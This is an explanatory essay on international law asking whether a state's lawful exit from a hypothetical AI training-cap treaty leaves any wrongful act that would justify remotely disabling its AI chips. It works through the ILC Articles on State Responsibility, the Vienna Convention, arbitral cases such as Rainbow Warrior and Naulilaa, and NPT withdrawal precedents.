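# Whether lawful withdrawal from an AI treaty leaves any wrongful act to answer with countermeasures

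## Countermeasures, treaty exit and remotely disabled chips

A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful, but that international law excuses because it responds to another state's breach and aims to make that state comply. States rely on countermeasures because no central authority reliably enforces their rights. If the target state breached no obligation, the excuse does not apply, and the state that acted against it has itself broken the law.

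This dependence causes trouble for any treaty that limits AI development. Suppose a state joins such a treaty and later gives notice under the exit clause. It complies with the treaty until the notice period ends, then starts training AI systems larger than the treaty allowed. Another party thinks this is dangerous and remotely disables the AI chips in the leaving state's data centers. The disabling state will want to call the shutdown a countermeasure. But the leaving state had a right to withdraw under the treaty, and it started the training only after the treaty stopped binding it, so it is not obvious that the shutdown responds to any wrongful act.

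No treaty of this kind was in force in December 2026, and no international court has ruled on a remote shutdown of AI chips. The rules on countermeasures are fairly well documented, but they are much older than the technology, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about how some of them apply to chips.

### Wrongful acts and the duties that follow

Most of the rules come from the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works on codifying international law for the United Nations, adopted them in 2001. It had chosen the topic in 1949, according to GCSP (2024), a security-policy center in Geneva. The Articles deal with what happens once a state breaks an international duty. They contain almost nothing about the duties themselves, which come from treaties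 and from custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when international law attributes an action or omission to it and that conduct breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 13, conduct is a breach only if the obligation binds the state when the conduct occurs. If a treaty caps AI training, a training run above the cap therefore violates the treaty only if it occurs while the state is still a party.

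A state that has committed a wrongful act owes cessation and reparation. Under Article 30, it must stop the act if it is still going on, and offer assurances against repetition if circumstances require them. Under Article 31, it must make good the whole injury. Reparation can be restitution (putting things back as they were), compensation, or satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology.

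An injured state can use countermeasures only to enforce these duties of cessation and reparation. If a state has validly left a treaty, demanding that it rejoin enforces neither duty, and neither does demanding that it observe the old cap out of prudence.

### Countermeasures and retorsion

Under Article 22, an act that breaks an obligation toward another state is not wrongful "if and to the extent" that it is a countermeasure taken under the conditions in Articles 49 to 54. In its commentary on *Countermeasures*, the Commission called an earlier wrongful act that injured the responding state "a fundamental prerequisite for any lawful countermeasure". It took this requirement from the International Court of Justice, which listed it first among its conditions for countermeasures in the 1997 Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

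Countermeasures are lawful only if the other state actually broke the law. A sincere belief that it did is not enough, and in the Commission's words a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril". If a state disables a data center's chips because it suspects secret training, and is wrong, it may itself have to end the shutdown and make reparation.

Retorsion covers unfriendly acts that break no obligation. The commentary's examples include limits on diplomatic contact, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Because these acts are lawful, retorsion, unlike a countermeasure, needs no legal justification or earlier breach. If no trade agreement obliges a government to allow sales of new AI chips to a state leaving the treaty, stopping those sales is retorsion, and the government can do it for almost any reason.

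Switching off chips that are already in another country is harder to classify legally. In a 2021 United Nations compilation, states gave their views on a related question, the legality of cyber operations. Brazil wrote that operations against information systems on another state's territory might breach that state's sovereignty. Australia described a different limit, the ban on intervention, which a state violates when it uses coercion to take away another state's control over matters it may freely decide, such as its economic system. Estonia acknowledged that views differ on what breaches sovereignty in cyberspace. There seems to be a fairly strong case under either rule against remotely shutting down a country's AI data centers, since this stops physical equipment from working and is meant to change national policy. No tribunal has tested this, though, and the answer depends heavily on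 how the remote lock works and what the host state agreed to when it accepted the chips.

### The conditions in Articles 49 to 54

The right to take countermeasures belongs in the first place to an injured state. Under Article 42 that means a state to which the responsible state owed the broken obligation individually. Where the obligation ran to a group of states, it means a member that the breach specially affects, or every member if the breach radically changes the position of them all. The six articles on countermeasures then come to this:

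- Under Article 49, an injured state may act only against the responsible state, only to induce cessation and reparation, and only by suspending its own obligations for the time being, as far as possible in a way that lets it resume them.
- Article 50 rules out countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force or that violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other peremptory norms (rules from which states may not depart even by treaty), and it leaves dispute settlement procedures and diplomatic inviolability intact.
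- Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question.
- Article 52 obliges the injured state to demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate before it acts, with an exception to the last two steps for urgent measures, and normally to stand down once the wrongful act has ceased and a court with binding powers has the dispute before it.
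- Under Article 53, the injured state must end its countermeasures as soon as the responsible state has met its duties of cessation and reparation.
- Article 54 leaves open how far states that are not themselves injured may take "lawful measures" in response to a breach of obligations that protect a wider group.

Under Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the general rules on countermeasures give way to special rules that states agree between themselves. An AI treaty could therefore forbid countermeasures between its parties, or set its own procedure for deciding when one party may act against another.

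### How much weight the Articles carry

The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in 2001 and has since commended them to governments. When the Assembly's legal committee discussed them again in October and November 2025, several delegations wanted to negotiate a convention, while others feared that negotiation would unsettle rules that already work, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. The committee settled on a resolution that commends the Articles again and postpones the question of a convention to 2028.

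Each article's binding force therefore depends on whether it reflects custom. Courts and tribunals have mostly treated the countermeasure rules as custom. The International Court relied on an earlier draft in the Danube case. In 2007 the arbitrators in Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico took the Court's position, "as confirmed by the ILC Articles", to be an authoritative statement of custom on countermeasures. They rejected Mexico's defense of a disputed tax because Mexico had not imposed it to induce the United States to comply with the North American Free Trade Agreement. The same year, a tribunal hearing a maritime dispute between Guyana and Suriname cited Article 50 when it refused to accept a threat of force as a countermeasure.

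Governments agree less on whether the rules on countermeasures are customary law. Brazil accepted in 2021 that the rules for attributing conduct to a state are custom but questioned whether those on countermeasures are. It cited divided views on state practice and the worry that strong states will abuse countermeasures against weak ones. The United States has expressed milder reservations. Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, said on its behalf that certain articles go beyond existing custom, without naming them, but also that the text is in widespread practical use. By contrast, CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, a collection of national positions kept by a cyber defense center in Estonia, includes statements by Canada, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic that treat limits on countermeasures as customary law. Views have also shifted since 2001. Switzerland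 (2025) told the legal committee that states may now take countermeasures collectively, at least where the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole.

These doubts have limited bearing on a lawful exit, because they concern procedure, who may act and, in Brazil's case, whether countermeasures are lawful at all, rather than the requirement of an earlier wrongful act. That requirement is older than the Articles. The Commission noted that at a League of Nations codification conference in 1930, every state that answered the question considered it indispensable for reprisals, the older name for this kind of self-help. A state that disables chips but cannot point to a breach would therefore gain little by arguing that the Articles are not binding.

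### How states leave treaties

Under Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from a treaty in the manner the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a party from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. An AI treaty without an exit clause might well leave a dissatisfied party with no lawful way to withdraw on its own.

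Arms control treaties have usually included terms for withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties with an AI agreement in mind. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed a party to leave when "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had the same wording, and the United States used it to leave in 2002. Lawyers call this a supreme interests clause. In its usual form, the withdrawing state itself decides whether such events have occurred and must state what they are. This gives it wide, though perhaps not unlimited, latitude.

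The clause normally comes with a notice period, the time between announcing withdrawal and its taking effect. The treaty still binds the departing state in full during that time. Finke's survey shows how much the length varies:

| Treaty | Notice before exit |
|---|---|
| New START (2010) | 3 months |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 6 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months |
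| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI treaty. He considers a rival outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and begins building a data center to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when building began would be free of the treaty by the time the rival could start training. A short notice period suits a party afraid of being overtaken, but it also shortens the time in which the remaining parties can hold the departing state to its obligations, which matters a great deal for the law of countermeasures.

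### Disabling chips from abroad

An AI chip could depend on outside permission to run. In one version, the chip runs only while it holds a valid digital license, which expires after a set period. Whoever controls the signing key can stop the chip remotely by not issuing the next license. In another version, the key holder sends a command to stop. Finke describes an arrangement from the literature in which the parties to an AI agreement jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. This remains a proposal, and Finke treats it as the optimistic scenario. The paper's recommendations assume that the parties have no such power.

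Sending a stop command and declining to renew a license may differ in law. The first is an action, while the second is an omission, which is wrongful only where the state had a duty to act. The legality of non-renewal would then depend largely on whether the disabling state still owed the leaving state renewals after the exit. Austria's 2024 position, which CCDCOE reproduces, is that the law of state responsibility does not justify planting "logic bombs" in another state's networks before any wrongful act. Locks that a state accepted when it joined a treaty differ because the state consented to them, although consenting to a lock's installation does not mean consenting to every later use of it.

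Governments have so far got no further than talks. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported on September 24, 2026, that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue while President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Within days they agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On November 19 Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before that meeting. None of this amounts to a treaty that caps training, and none of it includes an exit clause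 or shared keys.

### A case in four variants

In a hypothetical case, a treaty caps the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke assumes this kind of limit, and a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes one. Each party must keep all training on its territory under the cap, so a state fails in its own duty if a company there exceeds it. A party must give 12 months' notice before leaving. One state with 100,000 AI chips leaves the treaty. Other parties can lock all of these chips remotely, and one party does so after the exit.

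1. The leaving state gives notice and complies with the treaty until the 12 months are over. It then trains above the cap.
2. The leaving state gives notice but secretly trains above the cap during the notice period, using 20,000 of its chips for 60 days. The other parties discover this only after the exit has taken effect.
3. The leaving state declares that it is leaving with immediate effect and starts training above the cap at once, without waiting out the notice period.
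4. The leaving state gives the full 12 months' notice and stays under the cap throughout. In this variant the exit clause also requires a departing party to surrender its chips, and the leaving state refuses to hand them over.

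## The view that a lawful exit leaves nothing to answer

A lawyer for the leaving state in variant 1 would argue that the state had a duty to keep training under the cap, honored that duty while it lasted, and no longer has it. On this argument, the shutdown responds to no wrongful act and so cannot be a countermeasure. Each step relies on a rule that few international lawyers dispute. Anyone defending the shutdown must first answer this argument.

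### The argument step by step

The argument begins with Article 13, under which an act breaches an obligation only if the obligation was in force at the time. The International Law Commission described this as a guarantee against applying international law retrospectively. One of its examples comes from the 1850s, when an umpire named Bates decided claims about American slave ships that British authorities had seized, freeing the people on board. Although Britain had done much the same thing each time, Bates held it responsible only for the earlier seizures, because the slave trade was still lawful when they happened and states had prohibited it by the time of the later ones.

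A state that follows a treaty's exit clause uses a right that the other parties gave it. Under Article 70(1)(a) of the Vienna Convention, the end of a treaty "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform" it. When a single state withdraws from a treaty with many parties, paragraph 2 applies the same rule between that state and each of the others from the day the withdrawal takes effect. The others no longer owe the leaving state their treaty duties either, though the treaty continues among them. These rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", so the drafters of an AI treaty could set different ones.

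If a state begins a prohibited training run before it leaves the treaty and continues it afterwards, only the part before the exit is a breach. The Commission states in its commentary on continuing breaches that continuing conduct stops being wrongful once the obligation has ceased. This situation does not arise in variant 1, because the leaving state starts its large training run only after it is free to do so.

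Finally, the purpose of countermeasures is to enforce cessation and reparation. If the leaving state has committed no wrongful act, it has nothing to stop or repair, so the disabling state has no lawful demand that the shutdown could enforce.

### Grievance without breach

The requirement of a prior breach has applied even when the retaliating state had a real grievance. In October 1914, while Portugal was neutral in the First World War, Portuguese soldiers at Naulilaa, a frontier post in Angola, killed a German official and two officers after a confused exchange through an interpreter. German troops from South West Africa, now Namibia, attacked Portuguese posts in response, and Germany later defended the attacks as reprisals. The arbitrators rejected this defense in 1928. They held that a state may take reprisals only if the other state has first violated international law, and that the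 deaths at Naulilaa were not a violation because they resulted from a misunderstanding. They also faulted Germany for making no demand beforehand and for responding out of all proportion.

The law now forbids such armed reprisals whatever the provocation, but the Commission still cited the award to support requiring a prior breach. The award fits the AI case fairly well. Germany had lost three men and still had no right to retaliate, so a state that has so far lost nothing but fears what another state's AI system might do is in a weaker position.

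In a more recent case, Corn Products International, an American company, challenged a Mexican tax under the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The company made high fructose corn syrup in Mexico and sold most of it to soft drink bottlers. In December 2001 Mexico's Congress passed a 20 percent tax on drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar, the same tax that the tribunal considered in Archer Daniels Midland. The company said that its customers switched to cane sugar at once and that it had to close a plant. Mexico replied that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States, which it said had broken the agreement by keeping Mexican sugar out of its market and had then obstructed the panel that should have heard Mexico's complaint.

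The three arbitrators rejected the defense in the *Decision on Responsibility* (2008), published by ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes. Their main reason was that the agreement gave investors rights of their own. A countermeasure excuses an act only toward the state that broke the law, and the company was not that state. The same reasoning could matter for AI chips, since companies own many of them, but it would help a company only if a treaty gave it rights of its own against the state that disabled its chips.

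The arbitrators' other reason bears directly on a lawful exit. They had no jurisdiction over the United States, so they could not decide whether it had broken the agreement. Mexico argued that it needed no such ruling, only a genuine belief that it had a good case against the United States. The arbitrators disagreed, writing that a prior violation is "an absolute precondition of the right to take countermeasures", and Mexico had the burden of proving one. In 2009 the tribunal awarded the company about $58 million, according to *Corn Products v. Mexico*, a case record kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

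The arbitrators did not need to discuss prior breach, because Mexico's defense had already failed on the first ground. They also never found that the United States had complied with the agreement. The decision is therefore weaker authority than the phrase "absolute precondition" suggests. Still, Mexico lost after alleging a breach it could not prove, and it is hard to see how a disabling state could do better without a breach to allege.

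### Acting before a breach

The disabling state may argue that the other parties should be able to act on what they expect the leaving state to do, because a shutdown may come too late once that state has trained a dangerous system. Many lawyers accept that a state may use force in self-defense against an imminent armed attack. Countermeasures have no equivalent rule, because the duties they enforce arise only once there has been a breach.

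The Commission distinguished a breach that has occurred from one that other states only fear or expect. In the Danube case, the International Court found that Czechoslovakia committed a breach when it diverted the river, not while it was building the works to do so. The Commission also drew a comparison with contract law, where some national legal systems let one side end a contract and sue once the other definitively refuses to perform, even if performance is not yet due. It found no apparent equivalent in international law, though it noted that the Vienna Convention counts an unauthorized repudiation of a treaty as a material breach. That rule does not cover a withdrawal that follows the exit clause, because such a withdrawal is authorized.

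If the treaty caps only training, a leaving state can spend its notice period buying chips and building a data center, and announce that it will start an enormous training run on its first day outside the treaty, without violating it. The disabling state's position is then worse than Hungary's was in the Danube case, because Czechoslovakia was preparing to do something unlawful, while the leaving state's training run will be lawful by the time it happens. The drafters could change this by prohibiting the preparations too, since international law contains rules against threats and attempts.

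National positions on cyber operations are somewhat more flexible about timing, but they still require a wrongful act. Denmark's 2023 statement, which CCDCOE reproduces in *Countermeasures*, discusses a cyber operation that the target's defenses stop. Denmark holds that the target need not suffer actual harm before it takes countermeasures. But in Denmark's example the operation has already begun, and the countermeasure must still respond to a wrongful act.

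### Locks installed by agreement

Austria's 2024 statement against planting "logic bombs" in advance is the closest thing to a government position on remote locks. An analysis on Just Security, a law and policy forum, infers that Austria seems to regard the planting itself as a violation, most likely of the other state's sovereignty, even if nobody sets the bomb off, because only an otherwise unlawful act needs the excuse of a countermeasure.

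Austria's objection does not apply to installing a lock that the leaving state accepted when it joined the treaty, but it becomes relevant again when the disabling state uses the lock. After a lawful exit, the disabling state has a lawfully acquired means of shutting down the chips but no wrongful act to use it against. Its position is then not much better than that of a state that planted its code in secret. The shutdown could still be justified if the leaving state agreed in advance to this particular use, but the justification would then be consent, not the law of countermeasures.

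Leaving the lock in place may also become a problem. A state that leaves the treaty will probably withdraw its consent and try to remove the lock. If another party then hides a second lock in a software update, or secretly keeps its access, its conduct is quite close to what Austria describes. How far the original consent outlasts the exit depends on the treaty's terms.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI research

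After a lawful exit, the leaving state and the disabling state are in roughly the same position as two rivals that never had an AI treaty. Two American law professors, Corn and Jensen (2023), examined that situation in *“Attacking” Big Data*. They asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development, mainly by "data poisoning" (corrupting the data that a system learns from).

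A post in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack or a use of force, which rules out self-defense. In most cases, it also wouldn't be a prohibited intervention in American affairs. If it were, the post says, this would "perhaps open the door" to sabotage as a countermeasure. On this view, building powerful AI is ordinarily lawful, even when a rival state sees it as a serious threat to its security, so the rival has no breach to respond to.

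Corn and Jensen could identify no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, and they thought a carefully designed operation might violate no rule at all. If the disabling state accepts the strict view, its best argument may be that the shutdown was retorsion, which was lawful from the start and therefore needed no prior breach to justify it.

That argument is much harder to make for a chip lock than for data poisoning. On Corn and Jensen's account, the intended result matters most. If one state corrupts data to dictate another's actions, or to take away a choice that belongs to it, the operation may be coercive and so a prohibited intervention. Quietly spoiling a dataset may only slow a program down, but a party that locks all 100,000 chips until the leaving state returns to the old cap is openly trying to dictate that state's policy.

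### The nuclear comparison

Lawyers have considered lawful exits longest in connection with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars its non-nuclear members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its supreme interests clause lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. Joyner's two-part essay *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012) examines what would follow if Iran used that clause.

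Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, concluded that Iran's exit from the treaty would remove the "primary legal basis" for calling its nuclear program illegal. Iran would be on the same legal footing as Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which left. The international rules that bind Iran on developing and possessing nuclear weapons "would disappear". Its duty to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would also end, because the standard inspection agreement lasts only while a state belongs to the treaty.

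Some lawyers have argued that parts of the inspection duties survive withdrawal. Joyner rejected this, citing the two rules that the strict view relies on. Article 70 releases the departing state from further performance, and Article 13 means it cannot breach a duty it no longer has. He also denied that a departing state has any general duty to return nuclear equipment it received as a member. If he is right, a state that bought AI chips while it belonged to an AI treaty could normally keep them after leaving. He made an exception for separate agreements that require a return or continued inspections, which still bind the state on their own terms.

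Iran may yet test this analysis by withdrawing from the NPT. A member of its parliament introduced a bill to withdraw after the United States and Israel began strikes in February 2026 (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, Arms Control Association, 2026). Members were debating an exit again in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On November 23 the foreign ministry's spokesman said that Iran had made no decision, the Russian state outlet RT reported.

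North Korea's case is close to variant 1. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device on October 9, 2006. The New York County Lawyers' Association's committee on international law considered whether the test was lawful and concluded that North Korea had violated no current international obligation (NYCLA, 2007). The test would have been an important step toward a weapon that the treaty forbids, but North Korea was no longer a party.

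Flatoff calls North Korea's withdrawal illegal because the country did not give proper notice. The committee answered that the notice period had in any case run out three months after the 2003 announcement, more than three years before the test. A treaty with a 12-month notice period would leave more room for such a dispute, though in variant 1 the leaving state has served the full period.

Besides the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the committee had to consider a treaty banning nuclear tests, which North Korea had not signed and which was not in force, a 1992 declaration with South Korea, and customary law. Its reasoning on the declaration was rather thin. It accepted that North Korea could withdraw from it because circumstances had fundamentally changed, relying on North Korea's own allegation that the United States was stockpiling nuclear weapons in the South. Lawful withdrawal from a treaty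 ends only the duties under that treaty, so someone still has to check the state's other obligations.

### Variant 1 under the strict view

Suppose the leaving state in variant 1 gives notice on March 1 and keeps to the cap for the next 12 months. Its withdrawal takes effect the following March 1. On March 2 it starts a training run above the cap on its 100,000 chips, and on March 3 another party locks them all.

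The treaty no longer bound the leaving state on March 2, so under Article 13 the training run could not breach the treaty. The leaving state had committed no earlier breach and had met the exit clause's requirements. Unless some obligation outside the treaty forbids the training, the disabling state cannot name a wrongful act, and Article 22 does not excuse the shutdown. Careful warnings or a limited, reversible shutdown would not change this, because those conditions on countermeasures apply only once there is a breach.

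If the shutdown violates the leaving state's sovereignty or the ban on intervention, the leaving state becomes the injured state. It can demand that the disabling state unlock the chips and pay for the time they stood idle. If the disabling state refuses, the leaving state may take countermeasures of its own.

### The cost of this view

The strict view gives the other parties the least help when they may need it most. In variant 2, the leaving state secretly uses 20,000 chips for 60 days during the notice period, which amounts to 1.2 million chip-days of unlawful training. In variant 1, the leaving state uses all 100,000 chips and reaches the same total in 12 days without breaking any rule. If computing power is a fair measure of the danger, the state that waited soon becomes the more dangerous of the two, yet on the strict view the other parties cannot lawfully take countermeasures against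 it. The New York committee was uneasy about a similar result. It found North Korea's test lawful but called the law on nuclear testing unsatisfactory.

Defenders of the strict view can reply that a right to leave means little if the other parties may punish a state for using it. States have mostly respected such rights in arms control. According to Joyner, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, no state claimed that it had no legal right to leave, not even Russia, the other party. He also quotes a 2007 paper in which the United States conceded that the Non-Proliferation Treaty "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even if the reasons for it are frivolous. A government that expected its data centers to be shut down the day after it left an AI treaty might never join, or might join and refuse the locks.

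This reply is a strong argument against punishing the exit itself. It is a weaker defense of what the state does next, since a right to leave a treaty does not make all AI training lawful. But anyone who objects to the training must still identify a rule that it breaks, and after a lawful exit that rule can no longer come from the treaty. Governments that find this too risky can address it before they sign, because Article 70 applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise. They could negotiate a longer notice period or a duty that continues after a party has left, and a state that found those terms too burdensome could decline to join.

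## The view that breaches before exit can still be answered

The strict view succeeds in variant 1 because the leaving state never broke the treaty. In variant 2, the state secretly trained above the cap during the notice period, and the other parties found out only after it had left. Their lawyers can accept the whole strict argument and still point to a wrongful act, because the treaty still bound the state during the secret run.

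Nearly all international lawyers would accept that a state stays responsible for a breach it committed before leaving the treaty. But a countermeasure can only enforce what the state still owes, and it is much less clear what that is once the treaty no longer binds it.

### Responsibility outlasts the treaty

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases the parties from further performance when a treaty ends. Under Article 70(1)(b), however, the end of the treaty "does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation of the parties" created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. Both rules also apply when a single state withdraws from a treaty with many parties.

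The law of state responsibility is a firmer basis for this view than the Convention. The International Law Commission (2007) wrote in its commentaries that a state that has become responsible for a wrongful act remains responsible even if the obligation it breached later ends. A lawyer might object to relying on the Convention because a duty to repair a breach comes from failing to carry out a treaty, and Article 73 leaves questions of state responsibility aside.

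The Commission relied partly on two cases about territories under United Nations trusteeship. In the Northern Cameroons case of 1963, the International Court of Justice said that the end of a trusteeship would not extinguish a claim for damage the trustee had unlawfully caused during it. Nauru later sued Australia over phosphate lands, under a trusteeship agreement that had ended when Nauru became independent in 1968. In 1992 the Court allowed the claim to go ahead. The two countries settled the following year, so the Court never decided whether Australia had broken the agreement.

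According to the International Law Commission, the duty to make reparation also arises automatically, whether or not any state demands it or protests. The leaving state in variant 2 therefore owed reparation from the start of its secret run, even though no other government knew about the run yet.

A state also remains fully bound by the treaty during the notice period. In *Did North Korea's Nuclear Test Violate International Law?*, a 2006 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Christopher Le Mon argued that a state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must perform it in good faith throughout the three-month notice period, and stays responsible afterwards for any violations it committed as a party.

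Some treaties state this rule expressly. Under Article 127(2) of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, withdrawal does not discharge a state from obligations that arose while it was a party, including unpaid contributions. Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires six months' notice and keeps a state answerable for anything it did before its withdrawal took effect. An AI treaty could copy either clause. The general rule would probably lead to the same result, but an express clause would help the parties avoid a dispute about it.

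### Russia and the European Court of Human Rights

The Council of Europe expelled Russia on March 16, 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on September 16. Under the European clause, the European Court of Human Rights has continued to decide many cases about what Russia did before that date. Its Grand Chamber confirmed that it could still do so in January 2023, in Fedotova and Others v. Russia, a case about same-sex couples.

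In Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, decided on July 9, 2025, the Grand Chamber found Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine from 2014 onward, including the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. Russia had stopped taking part in the proceedings by then. The Court considered only conduct before September 16, 2022, although the war continued after that date.

The Court also ordered Russia to release without delay the people it had unlawfully detained in occupied Ukraine before that date and was still holding. A former party can therefore still have to undo the results of a breach it committed before leaving. The order is only a partial guide for an AI treaty, because the convention the Court applied has an express clause on departures, and other rules of international law that still bind Russia also protect the detainees. Russia has not complied with the judgment,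 which suggests why the parties to an AI treaty might want their own means of pressure.

### The Security Council on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause like the European one. But the UN Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously in September 2009, that a state remains responsible under international law for violations it committed before withdrawing. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes the resolution as non-binding. That status matters less for the affirmation about responsibility than for the resolution's new proposals, because the Council was restating an existing rule.

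Ford, the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation until January 2021, thinks it would be wrong to block every withdrawal, because a threatened country might one day have a sound reason to leave. But he sees no defense for a state that tries to "cure" a violation by withdrawing after being caught. France has likewise urged that violators should not escape accountability by leaving. Ford says governments have done almost nothing to turn such proposals into agreed consequences, partly because Russia and China do not want withdrawal to become too damaging for states such as Iran.

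### Cessation ends with the obligation

The other parties to an arms control treaty usually want cessation most, but the leaving state in variant 2 no longer owes it. The International Law Commission reads Article 30 as requiring a state to stop a wrongful act, or give assurances that it will not repeat it, only while the obligation is still in force. After the exit, the other parties cannot demand that the leaving state stay under the cap or promise to do so.

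Defenders of this view might reply that the breach is still going on, because the leaving state still has the illegally trained model. Article 14 makes this difficult, since a completed breach does not become a continuing one just because its effects last. The Commission's examples of such effects are the suffering that follows torture and the economic effects of taking someone's property. If the AI treaty limits only training, the breach ended when the secret training run ended, and the model is one of its effects. If the treaty also banned possession of such a model, keeping it would be a continuing breach, but only until the exit took effect.

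The date the other parties discover the secret run therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the leaving state gives notice on March 1, carries out the run from June 1 to July 30, and leaves the treaty the following March 1.

| Discovery | Can they demand that it stop? | Can they seek assurances against repetition? | Can they demand reparation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, during the run | Yes | Yes, for the rest of the notice period | Yes |
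| October, after the run but before exit | No, the run is over | Yes, for the rest of the notice period | Yes |
| April, after exit | No | No | Yes |

### The Rainbow Warrior arbitration

The leading case on a breach of an undertaking that has since expired is the Arbitral Tribunal's *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* (1990). On July 10, 1985, French intelligence agents bombed and sank the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland Harbour. Fernando Pereira, a Dutch citizen, drowned. The decision recounts that New Zealand arrested two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year prison sentences. France wanted them back, but New Zealand refused to let them go free.

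The two governments asked the UN secretary-general for a binding ruling. In July 1986 he told France to apologize and to pay $7 million, between the $9 million New Zealand wanted and the $4 million France had offered. New Zealand was to hand over the agents, and France was to keep them at a military base on Hao, an isolated island in French Polynesia, for three years. The agents could leave only if both governments agreed. France and New Zealand put these terms into binding agreements.

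Neither agent stayed for three years. In December 1987 France flew Mafart to Paris for medical treatment without New Zealand's consent and did not send him back. In May 1988 it also brought Prieur home. Her father was dying, and France removed her while still discussing the matter with New Zealand, according to Quimbee's *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)*, a summary for law students.

New Zealand asked for arbitration in September 1988. It wanted the tribunal to declare that France had broken the agreement and to order France to return both agents to Hao for the rest of their three years. The tribunal accepted that a medical emergency had justified Mafart's departure, but held that France had broken the agreement by not returning him afterwards. It also held that France had broken the agreement in Prieur's case.

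A majority of the tribunal, however, refused to order their return. It held that a state must cease a wrongful act only if the act is continuing and the rule it violates is still in force when the tribunal gives its order. The three years had run out in July 1989, and the award came in April 1990. New Zealand argued that time away from the island should not count toward the three years, but the majority treated the commitment as a fixed-term undertaking that had expired. Sir Kenneth Keith, New Zealand's appointee to the tribunal, dissented on this point.

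France was still responsible for its breaches. The tribunal found that France had caused New Zealand non-material damage by affronting the country's dignity and its highest judicial and executive authorities. As satisfaction, the tribunal publicly declared that France had violated its obligations. New Zealand had not requested compensation and the tribunal awarded none, but it recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendly relations between the two peoples.

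The case helps both sides in variant 2. It confirms that the leaving state stays responsible. But if the majority was right, the 60 days of secret training do not lengthen the notice period by 60 days, just as Mafart's months in Paris did not lengthen his term on Hao. Timing is also a problem. New Zealand filed its request with ten months left on the undertaking, and the award still came too late. A 12-month notice period could easily run out in the same way while the parties to an AI treaty argued before a tribunal.

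### Countermeasures that seek only reparation

In paragraph 8 of its commentary on Article 49, in *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission wrote that a state may take countermeasures to ensure reparation as well as cessation, provided it meets the other conditions. If countermeasures could enforce only cessation, a state that had finished its wrongful act would be immune from them, however serious the breach and even if it refused to make reparation. The other parties would then have no use for countermeasures in variant 2.

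This reasoning comes from the Commission rather than a court, but it fits the text of Article 49, which refers to both duties. It is also consistent with *Countermeasures to Ensure Compliance with Nuclear Non-Proliferation Obligations*, a chapter in a book on nuclear law, which concludes that states may use countermeasures against breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the chapter deals with non-compliance generally rather than with breaches by former parties.

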